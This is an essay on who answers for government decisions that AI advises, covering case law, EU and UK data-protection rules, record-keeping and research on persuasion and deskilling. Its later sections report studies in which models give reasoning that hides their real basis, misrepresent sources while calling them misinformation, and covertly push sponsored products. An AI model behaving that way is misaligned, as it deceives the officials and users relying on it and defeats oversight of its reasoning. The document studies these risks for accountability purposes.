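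Fear of blame can also push an official to accept the AI's advice. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the AI's role varied.

| What the mock jurors read | Sided against the radiologist: brain bleed | Sided against the radiologist: lung cancer |
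|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Suppose a housing official who follows wrong advice faces a 50% chance of blame, and one who overrides correct advice faces a 73% chance, as in the brain-bleed case. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong when it and the official disagree. The official's chance of blame is then 0.50 × *p* for following the advice and 0.73 × (1 − *p*) for overriding it. Overriding is safer for the official only if *p* is above 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.50), or about 59%. An official who thinks the AI is 55% likely to be wrong would therefore be safer signing a recommendation they disagree with.

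That calculation assumes both kinds of mistake are equally likely to be discovered, which is often false. A patient is much more likely to sue over a missed cancer than over an unnecessary scan, so the threat of a lawsuit should make radiologists more willing to accept an AI's alarms than its reassurances. Albright's study of Kentucky judges suggests that an official recommendation can also protect someone who makes a lenient decision.

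The mock jurors read short descriptions and didn't deliberate together, so real verdicts may differ. They were more forgiving of a radiologist who rejected a correct alarm if they knew how often the AI raised false alarms. A court or disciplinary panel should therefore hear the AI's error rates. It should also judge an official by the evidence and reasons on file at the time, and apply the same standard whether or not the official followed the advice.

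### Does requiring human oversight help?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 rely on human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. An agency can get around the restriction by adding someone who approves everything. People with real discretion often override the algorithm in the wrong cases. No policy in the survey defines "meaningful", and explanations, a popular way to make human involvement meaningful, can make people trust bad advice more.

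Green's larger complaint is that such policies create a false sense of security. They let an agency adopt a tool it doesn't trust to work alone, and give the agency someone to blame afterwards. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers' investigation, though the chief had himself admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had investigated badly, but the chief and the companies were responsible for giving them such a tool.

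The evidence since 2022 supports much of Green's argument. Doctors missed most of the errors made by the AI system CORA, and risk scores did not make judges measurably more accurate. But Green goes too far in suggesting that discretion doesn't improve outcomes. As Green acknowledges, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores.

In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score but not to let it determine a sentence. Rubel and colleagues praise the ruling because the judge must give independent reasons and so can't blame the score for the sentence. Green finds it contradictory, since a score that can't change a sentence is useless and one that does change it may introduce errors. They are judging the ruling by different standards. It can make judges answerable for their sentences without making them better at spotting bad scores.

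Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight", which would take place before an agency uses an algorithm:

1. **The agency justifies the system in writing.** It must show that the use doesn't cross a red line, that the decision doesn't need too much individual discretion, and that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes. If people are to supervise it, the agency must also produce evidence that they can do so effectively.
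2. **The public or an elected body approves or rejects it.** Green's model is a law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

This puts the agency's leaders on record before anything goes wrong, which would make it harder to blame a clerk later. But the review depends on the agency providing complete information. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a proposal that left out the income averaging, and a city council could be misled in the same way. The developer's next update could also make the approval out of date, so the agency would need to seek approval again after important changes.

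Defenders of human oversight can reply, with Schmitz and Bryson, that a named official, unlike a machine, has something to lose. That gives the official a reason to open the file, ask an awkward question or refuse to sign. Elish partly agrees. She thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because society can't hold a machine accountable in a way that serves justice.

The incentive works only if the official can make a mistake less likely. Suppose a wrongful eviction would be as bad for an official as losing £1,000, and checking the file cuts the chance of one from 3% to 1%. Checking is then worth £20 to the official, who will do it if they mind the effort less than losing £20. If the file doesn't contain the missing payment, checking doesn't change the chance. Raising the penalty to £10,000 then wouldn't make checking worthwhile, and would only encourage the official to find another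 job.

The person who answers for wrong advice should have control over the system that gave it. In FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, the lawyer Arthur Sidney argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system and accept responsibility when it fails. The head of an agency usually has that power.

### Who should answer for what

A workable arrangement makes each person answerable for what they control, and settles this before the first decision.

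| | What they control | What they should do | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Official** | The decision in a particular case | Read the file, record reasons, and report when there isn't enough time or information | Signing without reading when they had time to read; ignoring clear evidence |
| **Agency head** | The choice of system, its thresholds, staffing, and whether to suspend it | Get legal advice, test the system with the staff who will use it, and act on warnings | Unlawful rules, impossible workloads and ignored complaints |
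| **Developer** | The model, its updates and what buyers know about it | Disclose error rates and known weaknesses, keep records, and give notice of changes | Defects, unannounced changes and exaggerated claims |
| **Auditor** | The tests and the published findings | Examine real cases, plant errors, and publish the results | A favourable report without adequate testing; an undisclosed conflict of interest |

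Ministers answer separately for the aims they set, such as keeping exam results in line with earlier years.

Suppose the housing office evicts a tenant because the software missed a rent payment that someone had credited to the wrong account. If the tenant's receipt was in the file and the official had 20 minutes to read it, the official should answer for the eviction. If the official had only 100 seconds, the agency head should answer instead. If an update had stopped the software from matching payments to accounts, the developer should answer for the fault, and the agency head for installing the update without testing it. An auditor who had approved the system without checking any payments would have to explain that too. Several people can be fully responsible for the same eviction, so none of them should escape blame by proving that another was also at fault.

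The agency can enforce the developer's duties most easily when it buys the system. Santoro proposes that vendors demonstrate required safeguards before they win a contract. The contract should also require the developer to hand over records and send someone to answer questions after a serious failure. Without such terms, the agency may have to defend a recommendation it cannot investigate.

Auditors need legal powers because an agency that wants to hide a mistake won't volunteer the evidence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, a legal duty on officials to assist the Ombudsman's investigations, and stronger powers for the Ombudsman to obtain information. It also recommended that the government be able to investigate and discipline agency heads after they leave. This matters because the person who approved a large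 system may well have moved on by the time anyone discovers a fault in it.

The official's duty to report problems needs protection as well. If a housing officer writes to the agency head that 100 seconds isn't enough to check an eviction, the head should have to reply in writing and either change the workload or accept responsibility for the mistakes it causes.

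## How people can challenge a decision that AI advised

To get their home back, a wrongly evicted tenant has to find out what went wrong and persuade someone with the power to change the decision. Punishing whoever caused the eviction doesn't reverse it. Long before AI, courts ruled on cases in which officials signed other people's conclusions, and those rulings apply fairly well to AI recommendations. Newer laws give people rights specifically against automated decisions, but an agency can sometimes avoid those rights by having a person sign the decision.

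### Officials who adopt someone else's conclusions

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents sued, alleging that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on conversations with his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court ruled that "the one who decides must hear". Staff could collect and sift the evidence, but the Secretary had to consider it himself. His order mentioned "careful consideration of the entire record", but the Court refused to treat that as proof, because an official could then satisfy the law simply by claiming to have considered the evidence.

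The Secretary then testified that he had dipped from time to time into the record, which contained about 10,000 pages of testimony. He had read the agents' written arguments and discussed the case with his staff, who drafted 180 findings. He signed these after changing a few of the fees, and described the order as "my own independent reactions to the findings".

In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the US Supreme Court struck down the Secretary of Agriculture's order setting maximum rates for livestock market agents. The Court was willing to assume that the Secretary had understood the evidence. The "vital defect" was that the staff who wrote the findings had also argued the government's case, and the agents saw the findings only when the order arrived. When the Court refused to rehear the case five weeks later, it added that the Secretary had not based the findings on his own consideration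 of the evidence.

A benefits official who reads and reacts to an AI's findings is in much the same position. Under the 1936 rule, the official could use an AI's summary of the evidence but would still have to weigh that evidence. Under the 1938 ruling, the claimant should see the AI's findings in time to answer them, at least if the agency set up the AI to build a case against claimants, as it might with a fraud detector. In both cases, the court was interpreting a law that required a "full hearing", so the rulings don't cover every decision an agency makes.

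The affected person may still be unable to prove that the official weighed nothing. When the stockyards dispute returned to court, the agents' lawyers questioned the Secretary about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court ruled that he should never have had to answer, reasoning that a judge could not be questioned that way and that officials deserved the same respect. The Court later allowed such questions if the challenger first made a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, which is hard to do without already knowing what happened.

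Computer logs might help by showing whether the official opened the medical file, so a court wouldn't have to ask what the official was thinking. Government lawyers could reply that the 1941 ruling also protects "the manner and extent" of an official's study of the record. A court would then have to decide whether opening a file is part of the official's reasoning or just an action.

The 1936 case also offers an argument for giving AI open authority. The US Supreme Court did not decide whether the Secretary could delegate his duty to an assistant, but it reasoned that if he could, the assistant would have to both hold the hearing and make the order. By the same reasoning, if an AI is going to weigh the evidence, the legislature should let it decide openly instead of having an official sign the result.

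English courts reach a similar result by asking who made the decision. In *Lavender (H.) & Son Ltd v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on good farmland, and the housing minister refused permission. His policy was not to release such land if the agriculture minister objected. The Queen's Bench Division quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect decided the case. The housing minister could give his colleague's objection a lot of weight, but he had treated it as a veto.

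An instruction to "follow the AI's recommendation unless it reports low confidence" could be challenged on the same ground, as could a computer form that gave officials no way to disagree. Without such an instruction or form, the claimant would have a much harder case, because an official who follows the AI's recommendations 95% of the time may do so because they think those recommendations are right.

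A minister might try to defend the AI's decision as the minister's own. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a civil servant had requisitioned a food factory under a minister's powers. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision, reasoning that ministers have far too many duties to perform in person, so officials act in their name and the minister answers to Parliament for the result. In *Lewisham Borough Council v Roberts* (1949), one judge in the same court said this was not even delegation, because the officials' acts are "equally acts of the minister".

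The practical argument applies even more strongly to software, which can handle far more cases than civil servants can. But the *Carltona* rule depends on responsible officials whom the minister can choose and discipline, and an AI isn't one. Albania's Constitutional Court similarly described the virtual minister Diella as a program without legal capacity. Britain's Parliament doesn't seem to have relied on *Carltona* for computers. The Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows a computer to make benefit decisions, as long as an officer is responsible for its operation.

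Without a law like that, the affected person can lose the benefit of a favourable decision. In 2018 an Australian court considered a case in which a tax officer had used a computer template to produce a letter that seemed to cancel the interest on a man's tax debt. The majority held that the letter didn't bind the tax office, because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding to cancel the interest. An agency could use the same argument to disown any automated decision that favoured the citizen.

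### Rights against automated decisions

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose formula the developer kept secret. Loomis wanted to know how the score worked. In 2016 the state's supreme court ruled that he did not need to see the formula, because he could check the questionnaire answers and criminal records that went into the score. The court also ruled that a risk score must not determine a sentence, and it required future reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges that the formula is secret and that studies suggest such tools might wrongly rate minority offenders as high-risk.

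A defendant in Wisconsin can correct a wrong conviction date, but can't dispute how much the date counted toward the score. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Nobody could test this, because he hadn't written down a sentence before seeing the score.

European law gives people more ways to challenge a decision if it counts as automated. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person must then have safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human step in, to give their side and to contest the result. They can also ask for meaningful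 information about the logic involved.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided how the EU's rules on automated decisions apply when a person or company acts on a machine's score. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because the lender wouldn't know how it worked and the agency could say it hadn't made the decision.

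That reasoning fits a government department that buys recommendations from a supplier. It should also apply to a department that runs its own system, although the court was dealing with two separate organisations. A department that both produces the score and makes the decision can't claim quite the same excuse. It is unclear how strongly an official must rely on a score for the reasoning to apply, and a claimant is unlikely to have test results showing how much the advice changes officials' decisions.

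A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found her a bad credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the company had used her data to reach that result. A formula alone would not be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which would weigh her interest against the company's.

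That standard would have helped Loomis a good deal. Without seeing the formula, he could have learned, for example, whether one fewer arrest would have changed his score.

### What counts as human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Act also allows many more fully automated decisions than before, with a right to human review, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

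Guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, helps define "meaningful" review. Reviewers must do more than routinely apply the recommendation. They need the authority and competence to reject it, and they should consider all the available data as well as factors the system left out. An official with 100 seconds per case could not do this, even with formal authority to reject the recommendation.

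The British test and the *SCHUFA* ruling can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Suppose an official spends 20 minutes on each file but always defers to the AI on the medical question that determines the result. A British agency could fairly argue that the official's involvement was meaningful. Under *SCHUFA*, the claimant could argue that the official drew so strongly on the AI's recommendation that the recommendation was itself the decision.

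Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used to decide who is eligible for public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Even if developers make all of this possible, officials may not have time to do it.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was originally due to apply to benefits, employment, education and similar uses from 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a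 change. A claimant whose benefits office installs a system in 2027 may therefore have to wait three years for this protection.

The EU may also change Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under a European Commission proposal, Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states removed this change from a draft compromise. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They must now negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 still applies.

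### How a human signature can remove rights

Most of these rights apply only when no human is involved in the decision, so an agency can avoid its duties by adding one. Suppose a benefits office refuses 1,000 claims automatically and 200 people ask for a human review. At 40 minutes each, the reviews take about 133 hours of staff time. If an official instead spends ten seconds approving each refusal, the office needs less than three hours, and claimants lose their right to a proper review because the office can argue that none of the decisions was solely automated.

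A court would probably reject the office's argument if it knew about the ten seconds. But the office holds the staffing figures and logs, and a claimant who sees only an official's name has no reason to ask for them. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, which helps people who challenge a decision, but they are unlikely to challenge it if the AI's advice is undisclosed.

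People in Britain who lose a disability benefit can ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal, whether a person or an AI made the decision. The tribunal reviews the evidence afresh, and in recent years claimants have won well over half of the hearings about the main disability benefit. But many people never appeal, and an eviction or a cancelled payment can harm people before a tribunal hears their case.

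Lawmakers could avoid the problem by granting rights whenever AI influences a decision, instead of only when no human is involved. Article 86 of the AI Act does this. If an authority seriously harms someone with a decision based on a high-risk system's output, that person can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made it. The right depends on the Act's high-risk categories, which the EU has postponed, so it may be of little use before December 2027. It also provides only an explanation, so the person still needs a tribunal or reviewer to change the result.

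### Should the advice stay private?

Governments have often kept internal advice from the people it affects. In 1915 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that an owner whose house had been closed as unfit to live in had no right to see the inspector's report. British freedom of information law still lets the government withhold some policy discussions, as well as information whose release would be likely to inhibit the "free and frank provision of advice".

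The usual argument for keeping advice confidential is that human advisers may tone down an unpopular warning if they expect to read it in a newspaper. The official who questions an AI has a career to protect, even though the AI does not. A minister who knows that every prompt will become public may not ask for a simple explanation of quantum computing, or for the best arguments against the government's own policy. Some would use a private account instead, which would leave no official record.

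Keeping AI advice private can also make ministers take responsibility for their decisions. If the public knows that an AI recommended closing a hospital, the minister can use the recommendation to deflect blame, much as ministers used "the science" during the pandemic. If the AI recommended keeping it open, critics can attack the minister for rejecting its advice and never discuss whether the hospital should close. A minister who can't mention the advice has to defend the closure on its merits. Officials also have a less respectable reason to prefer secrecy, because people trust them less when they admit using AI.

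A British case in 2025 tested these arguments on a small scale. The magazine *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain ChatGPT conversations that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had held in his official capacity. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. His department said the tool did not replace officials' advice.

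The records caused some embarrassment, but it is hard to see how their release damaged the government. Kyle's questions were sensible for a busy minister. The release would have been a better test if he had asked about something he was about to decide. The release also showed how little a conversation log reveals, because readers could see what ChatGPT told him about small businesses but not whether he believed it or changed a policy because of it.

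The case for publication is strongest where the AI supplies facts or options that the official can't easily check. Outsiders may spot a false claim, notice that the model favours its supplier's interests, or find that the department has been ignoring good advice. In the United States, the trade-secret exemption from freedom of information law makes this harder. In *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) point out that the exemption protects technical information about the digital tools agencies buy from disclosure, and warn that suppliers who configure and update these tools can partly control what an agency sees.

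The candour argument is much weaker when the decision concerns one person. A minister weighing policies needs room to consider bad ideas, but a benefits official applying a legal test shouldn't need to say anything about a claimant that the claimant isn't allowed to see. A reasonable compromise would be to publish AI advice on policy after a fixed delay, as Britain did with the minutes of its interest-rate meetings, and to give advice about an individual to that individual straight away. The public has no right to see that person's medical details. An agency may also have to withhold parts of the advice to protect a witness or a fraud investigation, but it should give those parts to the tribunal.

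### What the record should contain

American courts often review decisions by agencies that know far more about the subject than judges do. Even when a court can't judge whether a technical decision was right, it can check whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, not ones it invented afterwards. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests borrowing this method for AI.

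The requirements that officials consider the whole record and give reasons for their decisions need some adjustment when an AI advises them. An AI can process 300 pages in seconds, so "the whole record" may have gone through the system without any official considering it. An official can also ask the AI to write the reasons for accepting its recommendation. A useful record therefore has to show separately what the AI contributed and what the official thought.

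| What the office records | What a claimant or tribunal can check |
|---|---|
| The question put to the AI, including earlier attempts | Did the official keep asking until a convenient answer appeared? |
| The model version, its instructions and the documents it received | Did an update or a missing document cause the mistake? |
| The recommendation, exactly as the official saw it | Did the official follow it, in full or in part? |
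| The alternatives, and how close they came | Was this a borderline case? |
| The official's own view before seeing the recommendation | Did the advice change the decision? |
| The official's reasons for following or departing from it | Did the official consider the point in dispute? |

The software can save the first four items automatically. It should keep the original output, because a language model may give a different answer when someone repeats the question. The last two items take the official's time. At 100 seconds per case, one minute of writing would use more than half the available time. An office could limit the full record to refusals and a random sample of approvals. If its officials don't have time for even that, the office has a weak case for claiming that they make the decisions.

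Officials should enter their reasons before the decision goes out, and nobody should be able to edit them later. The form should reject "I agree with the recommendation" because it isn't a reason. Keeping such records would also make officials easier to sue, which is probably the main reason agencies won't keep them unless the law requires it.

### A refused disability benefit

Suppose a woman with multiple sclerosis claims a benefit that requires eight points. An official reads her file and provisionally gives her eight, including two because she needs help with cooking. The AI recommends six, with none for cooking, because a clinic note describes her as cooking for her family. The note is three years old, and her condition has since got much worse. The official changes the score to six and refuses the claim.

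The same mistake would look very different to her under each arrangement. In the last column, the AI decided the claim itself, so no official formed a view.

| | Undisclosed advice | Disclosed advice, with the full record | Open AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What she can see** | An official's name, six points and the statement that she can cook without help | The AI's recommendation, the old note, and the official's change from eight points to six | The system's name, six points, and an explanation that she would have scored eight without the note |
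| **What she can dispute** | The result | The result, the note, and whether the official really decided | The result, the note, and whether the system handles old evidence properly |
| **Who looks at it next** | The department, then a tribunal | The department, then a tribunal | A human reviewer, then a tribunal |

If the AI's advice is undisclosed, the claimant knows the statement about cooking is wrong but not where it came from. She may spend weeks gathering proof of her diagnosis, which nobody disputes. If she appeals, the old note that the AI misread will probably be in the tribunal papers, but nothing will show that it led to her being refused the benefit. She could still win by describing what happens when she tries to cook. The tribunal would then correct her case without learning of the AI's mistake, and the system could go on making it with other claimants.

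If she has the full record, she can answer the note with one recent letter from her doctor. She can also ask why the official abandoned a correct score, and argue under *Lavender* that the AI in effect decided, or under British data protection law that the official's involvement wasn't meaningful. If all she had was a line in the refusal letter that "the department uses AI to support its decisions", she could do almost none of this.

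If the AI holds authority openly, she gets the rights that come with an automated decision without having to argue over whether the official was really involved. Because the claim uses health data, the British government would need to meet the 2025 Act's stricter conditions as well as rely on the law that allows computers to decide benefits. Her main risk is that the human reviewer just runs the file through the system again, in which case the old note will probably produce another six. The reviewer has to read her new evidence, form a view before seeing the system's answer, and have the power to award the benefit.

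She would do better still if she could see the findings before anyone refused her claim, as the stockyard agents should have been able to in the 1930s. The office could send her a draft decision listing the evidence against her and give her two weeks to reply. She would notice the date on the clinic note at once and could correct it by phone instead of appealing.

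## When the AI knows more than the official

The benefit claimant could correct the AI because she knew the clinic note was out of date. An official may have only the file that the AI has already read, and the better the AI reads it, the less useful the official's power to refuse becomes.

### A model of who really decides

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled this problem for a boss who has the legal right to choose a project and a subordinate who investigates the options. Applied to an official and an adviser, the model works as follows:

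1. The official studies the case and learns which decision is best with probability *E*. Otherwise the official learns nothing.
2. The adviser learns the same facts with probability *e*, and recommends whichever decision suits the adviser best.
3. An informed official decides alone. An uninformed official follows an informed adviser, provided their interests are close enough.

The official therefore has real authority in a share *E* of cases, and the adviser in a share (1 − *E*)*e*.

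| | Official decides | Adviser decides | Neither is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***E* = 0.6, *e* = 0.7** | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| ***E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.99** | 10% | 89% | 1% |

The law is the same in both rows. The second official may work as hard as the first but have more complicated files.

In the model, officials also study cases less as their adviser improves. Let *B* be the best decision's value to the official, and *α* the average fraction of that value they get by following an informed adviser. Becoming informed is worth (1 − *αe*)*B* to the official. With *α* at 0.8, this value falls from 0.44*B* when *e* is 0.7 to about 0.21*B* when *e* is 0.99.

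Suppose *E* falls from 0.44 to 0.21 as the adviser's knowledge grows. The adviser's share of decisions then doubles, from 39% to 78%, partly because the adviser knows more and partly because the official checks less. The official's time may do more good elsewhere, so checking less isn't necessarily lazy. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgent deadlines also increase the adviser's real authority.

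Their main argument for handing over formal authority doesn't apply to AI. A human subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate, because the work is less likely to be wasted. An AI will examine a file just as thoroughly whoever signs the decision.

### When the adviser's interests differ

In the basic model, the adviser's favourite decision is never worse for the official than doing nothing, so an uninformed official has no reason to refuse it. Aghion and Tirole note that if some options would do real harm, the official can withhold approval until the adviser has ruled those options out. The power to refuse is then useful even to an official who knows nothing about the case, but only if the adviser can supply evidence the official can check.

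An AI's recommendations may favour its supplier or follow a badly written instruction. Unlike the official in the model, a real official has to guess how far the adviser's interests differ from their own.

People may follow an AI even when they know about a conflict of interest. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. The chatbot had just as much influence when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund had significantly less influence.

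### Choosing what the official sees

Suppose a housing official would rather offer a tenant a repayment plan than evict them, but would rather evict in 60 days than in 30. If the AI lists only the two evictions, the official will choose 60 days and may write sincere reasons for it. An auditor who checks overrides will find nothing wrong, because the official made a real choice between the options on the screen.

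Human staff have this power too. According to the New Zealand Initiative's *The digital democracy dividend*, council employees control what information reaches elected councillors, decide which questions reports address and frame the options. Councillors often work part-time and have no researchers of their own. An AI that answered to the councillors could make them less dependent on staff, although they would then depend on the AI.

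Small changes to a question can also change the advice. In small-scale tests, AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* varied details that an official might include in a prompt. In one case, replacing the name of a centre-left German politician with that of a centre-right one reversed the answer about which policy the evidence "most strongly supports". Other changes of this kind had no such effect, so an official couldn't easily predict which changes would matter.

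Outsiders know little about what officials ask chatbots. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often used a chatbot for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements may be true if the ministry doesn't count structuring his thoughts as part of that role. But a chatbot that organises a minister's thoughts can influence policy before anyone drafts options.

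### How persuasive AI is

The largest persuasion experiments are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about political issues. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to give people facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

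Firm opinions seem harder to move. Scientific American describes a study of more than 2,000 American adults in which a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and people's preferences shifted by only a couple of points.

Changing what people do may be easier than changing what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The models and methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause. An official who already leans towards a decision might be similarly easy to push into making it.

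Active persuasion can affect people's choices far more than the order of a list. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| First in ordinary search results | 22.4% |
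| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| A chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| A chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference. When the chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing, fewer than 15% of participants noticed any bias.

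None of these experiments tested officials. Officials usually know their subject better than the participants did, and have to justify their decisions. But participants had one short conversation about something that mattered little to them, whereas an official may consult the same AI every day for years. The researchers also told the models to persuade. A government presumably wouldn't do that, but a supplier that rewarded a model whenever officials accepted its advice might get a similar result.

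### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An official who can't judge a recommendation may rely on the reasons the AI gives for it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not show how they reached their conclusion. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) explains that a model may produce a justification after settling on an answer, or rely on important computations that the text doesn't describe. No leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests for these problems.

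Research from late 2026 suggests that the problem will get worse. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models can solve problems without writing down any steps and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. The methods developers use to improve models tend to increase both abilities. Both measures are imperfect, but the researchers expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

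An AI's stated reasons can also make a bad answer look responsible. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports tests in which models misrepresented sources that conflicted with what their training favoured. Sometimes the models didn't mention the change in their written reasoning. In other cases they dismissed the source as misinformation, so a reader who didn't know the original instructions might have approved of the answer.

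The facts an AI cites to an official can be true without being the reason for its recommendation. If the AI recommends eviction and cites two missed rent payments, the official can check that the tenant missed them, but not whether they led to the recommendation. The office can test this by removing the two payments from a copy of the file and running the AI on that copy several times. If the AI still recommends eviction, something else was enough to produce that result, and the official shouldn't tell the tenant that the payments decided the case.

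### Losing the skill to disagree

Officials who rely on an AI may also become worse at their work. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI that marks possible growths in the bowel on the screen during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI, before and after its introduction. In the three months before, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4%.

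The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed between the two periods. The estimated fall of six percentage points is large, but the confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill after doctors used AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

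| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after the AI, once adjusted for differences between patients. Some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

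The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian hospitals had taken it away. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would reassure a government planning to switch a system off, but not one that keeps the system and expects its officials to catch mistakes, because those officials, like the Polish doctors, would still be using AI.

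Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from judging whether a tenant will pay, and nobody seems to have run a comparable study of officials. New officials could be at greater risk than experienced ones, because they may never learn to decide without the AI.

### One adviser for many offices

Suppose 100 councils ask whether a new law lets them evict tenants who are waiting for a benefit payment, and an AI gets such questions wrong 2% of the time. If each council has its own adviser with that error rate, and the errors are independent, about two councils will get the law wrong, and a tenant's lawyer can point to the other 98. If every council uses the same model, there is a 2% chance that all 100 will get it wrong, and otherwise none will. The average number of mistakes is the same, but if the shared model is wrong, no council will have the right answer for the lawyer to point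 to.

When 100 officials sign decisions based on similar AI advice, they appear to have reached 100 separate conclusions, which makes their shared reliance on AI harder to see. This could also happen inside one government, for instance with the Emirati Cabinet's AI advisers. AlgorithmWatch warns that apparent agreement among officials may only reflect similar answers to similar prompts.

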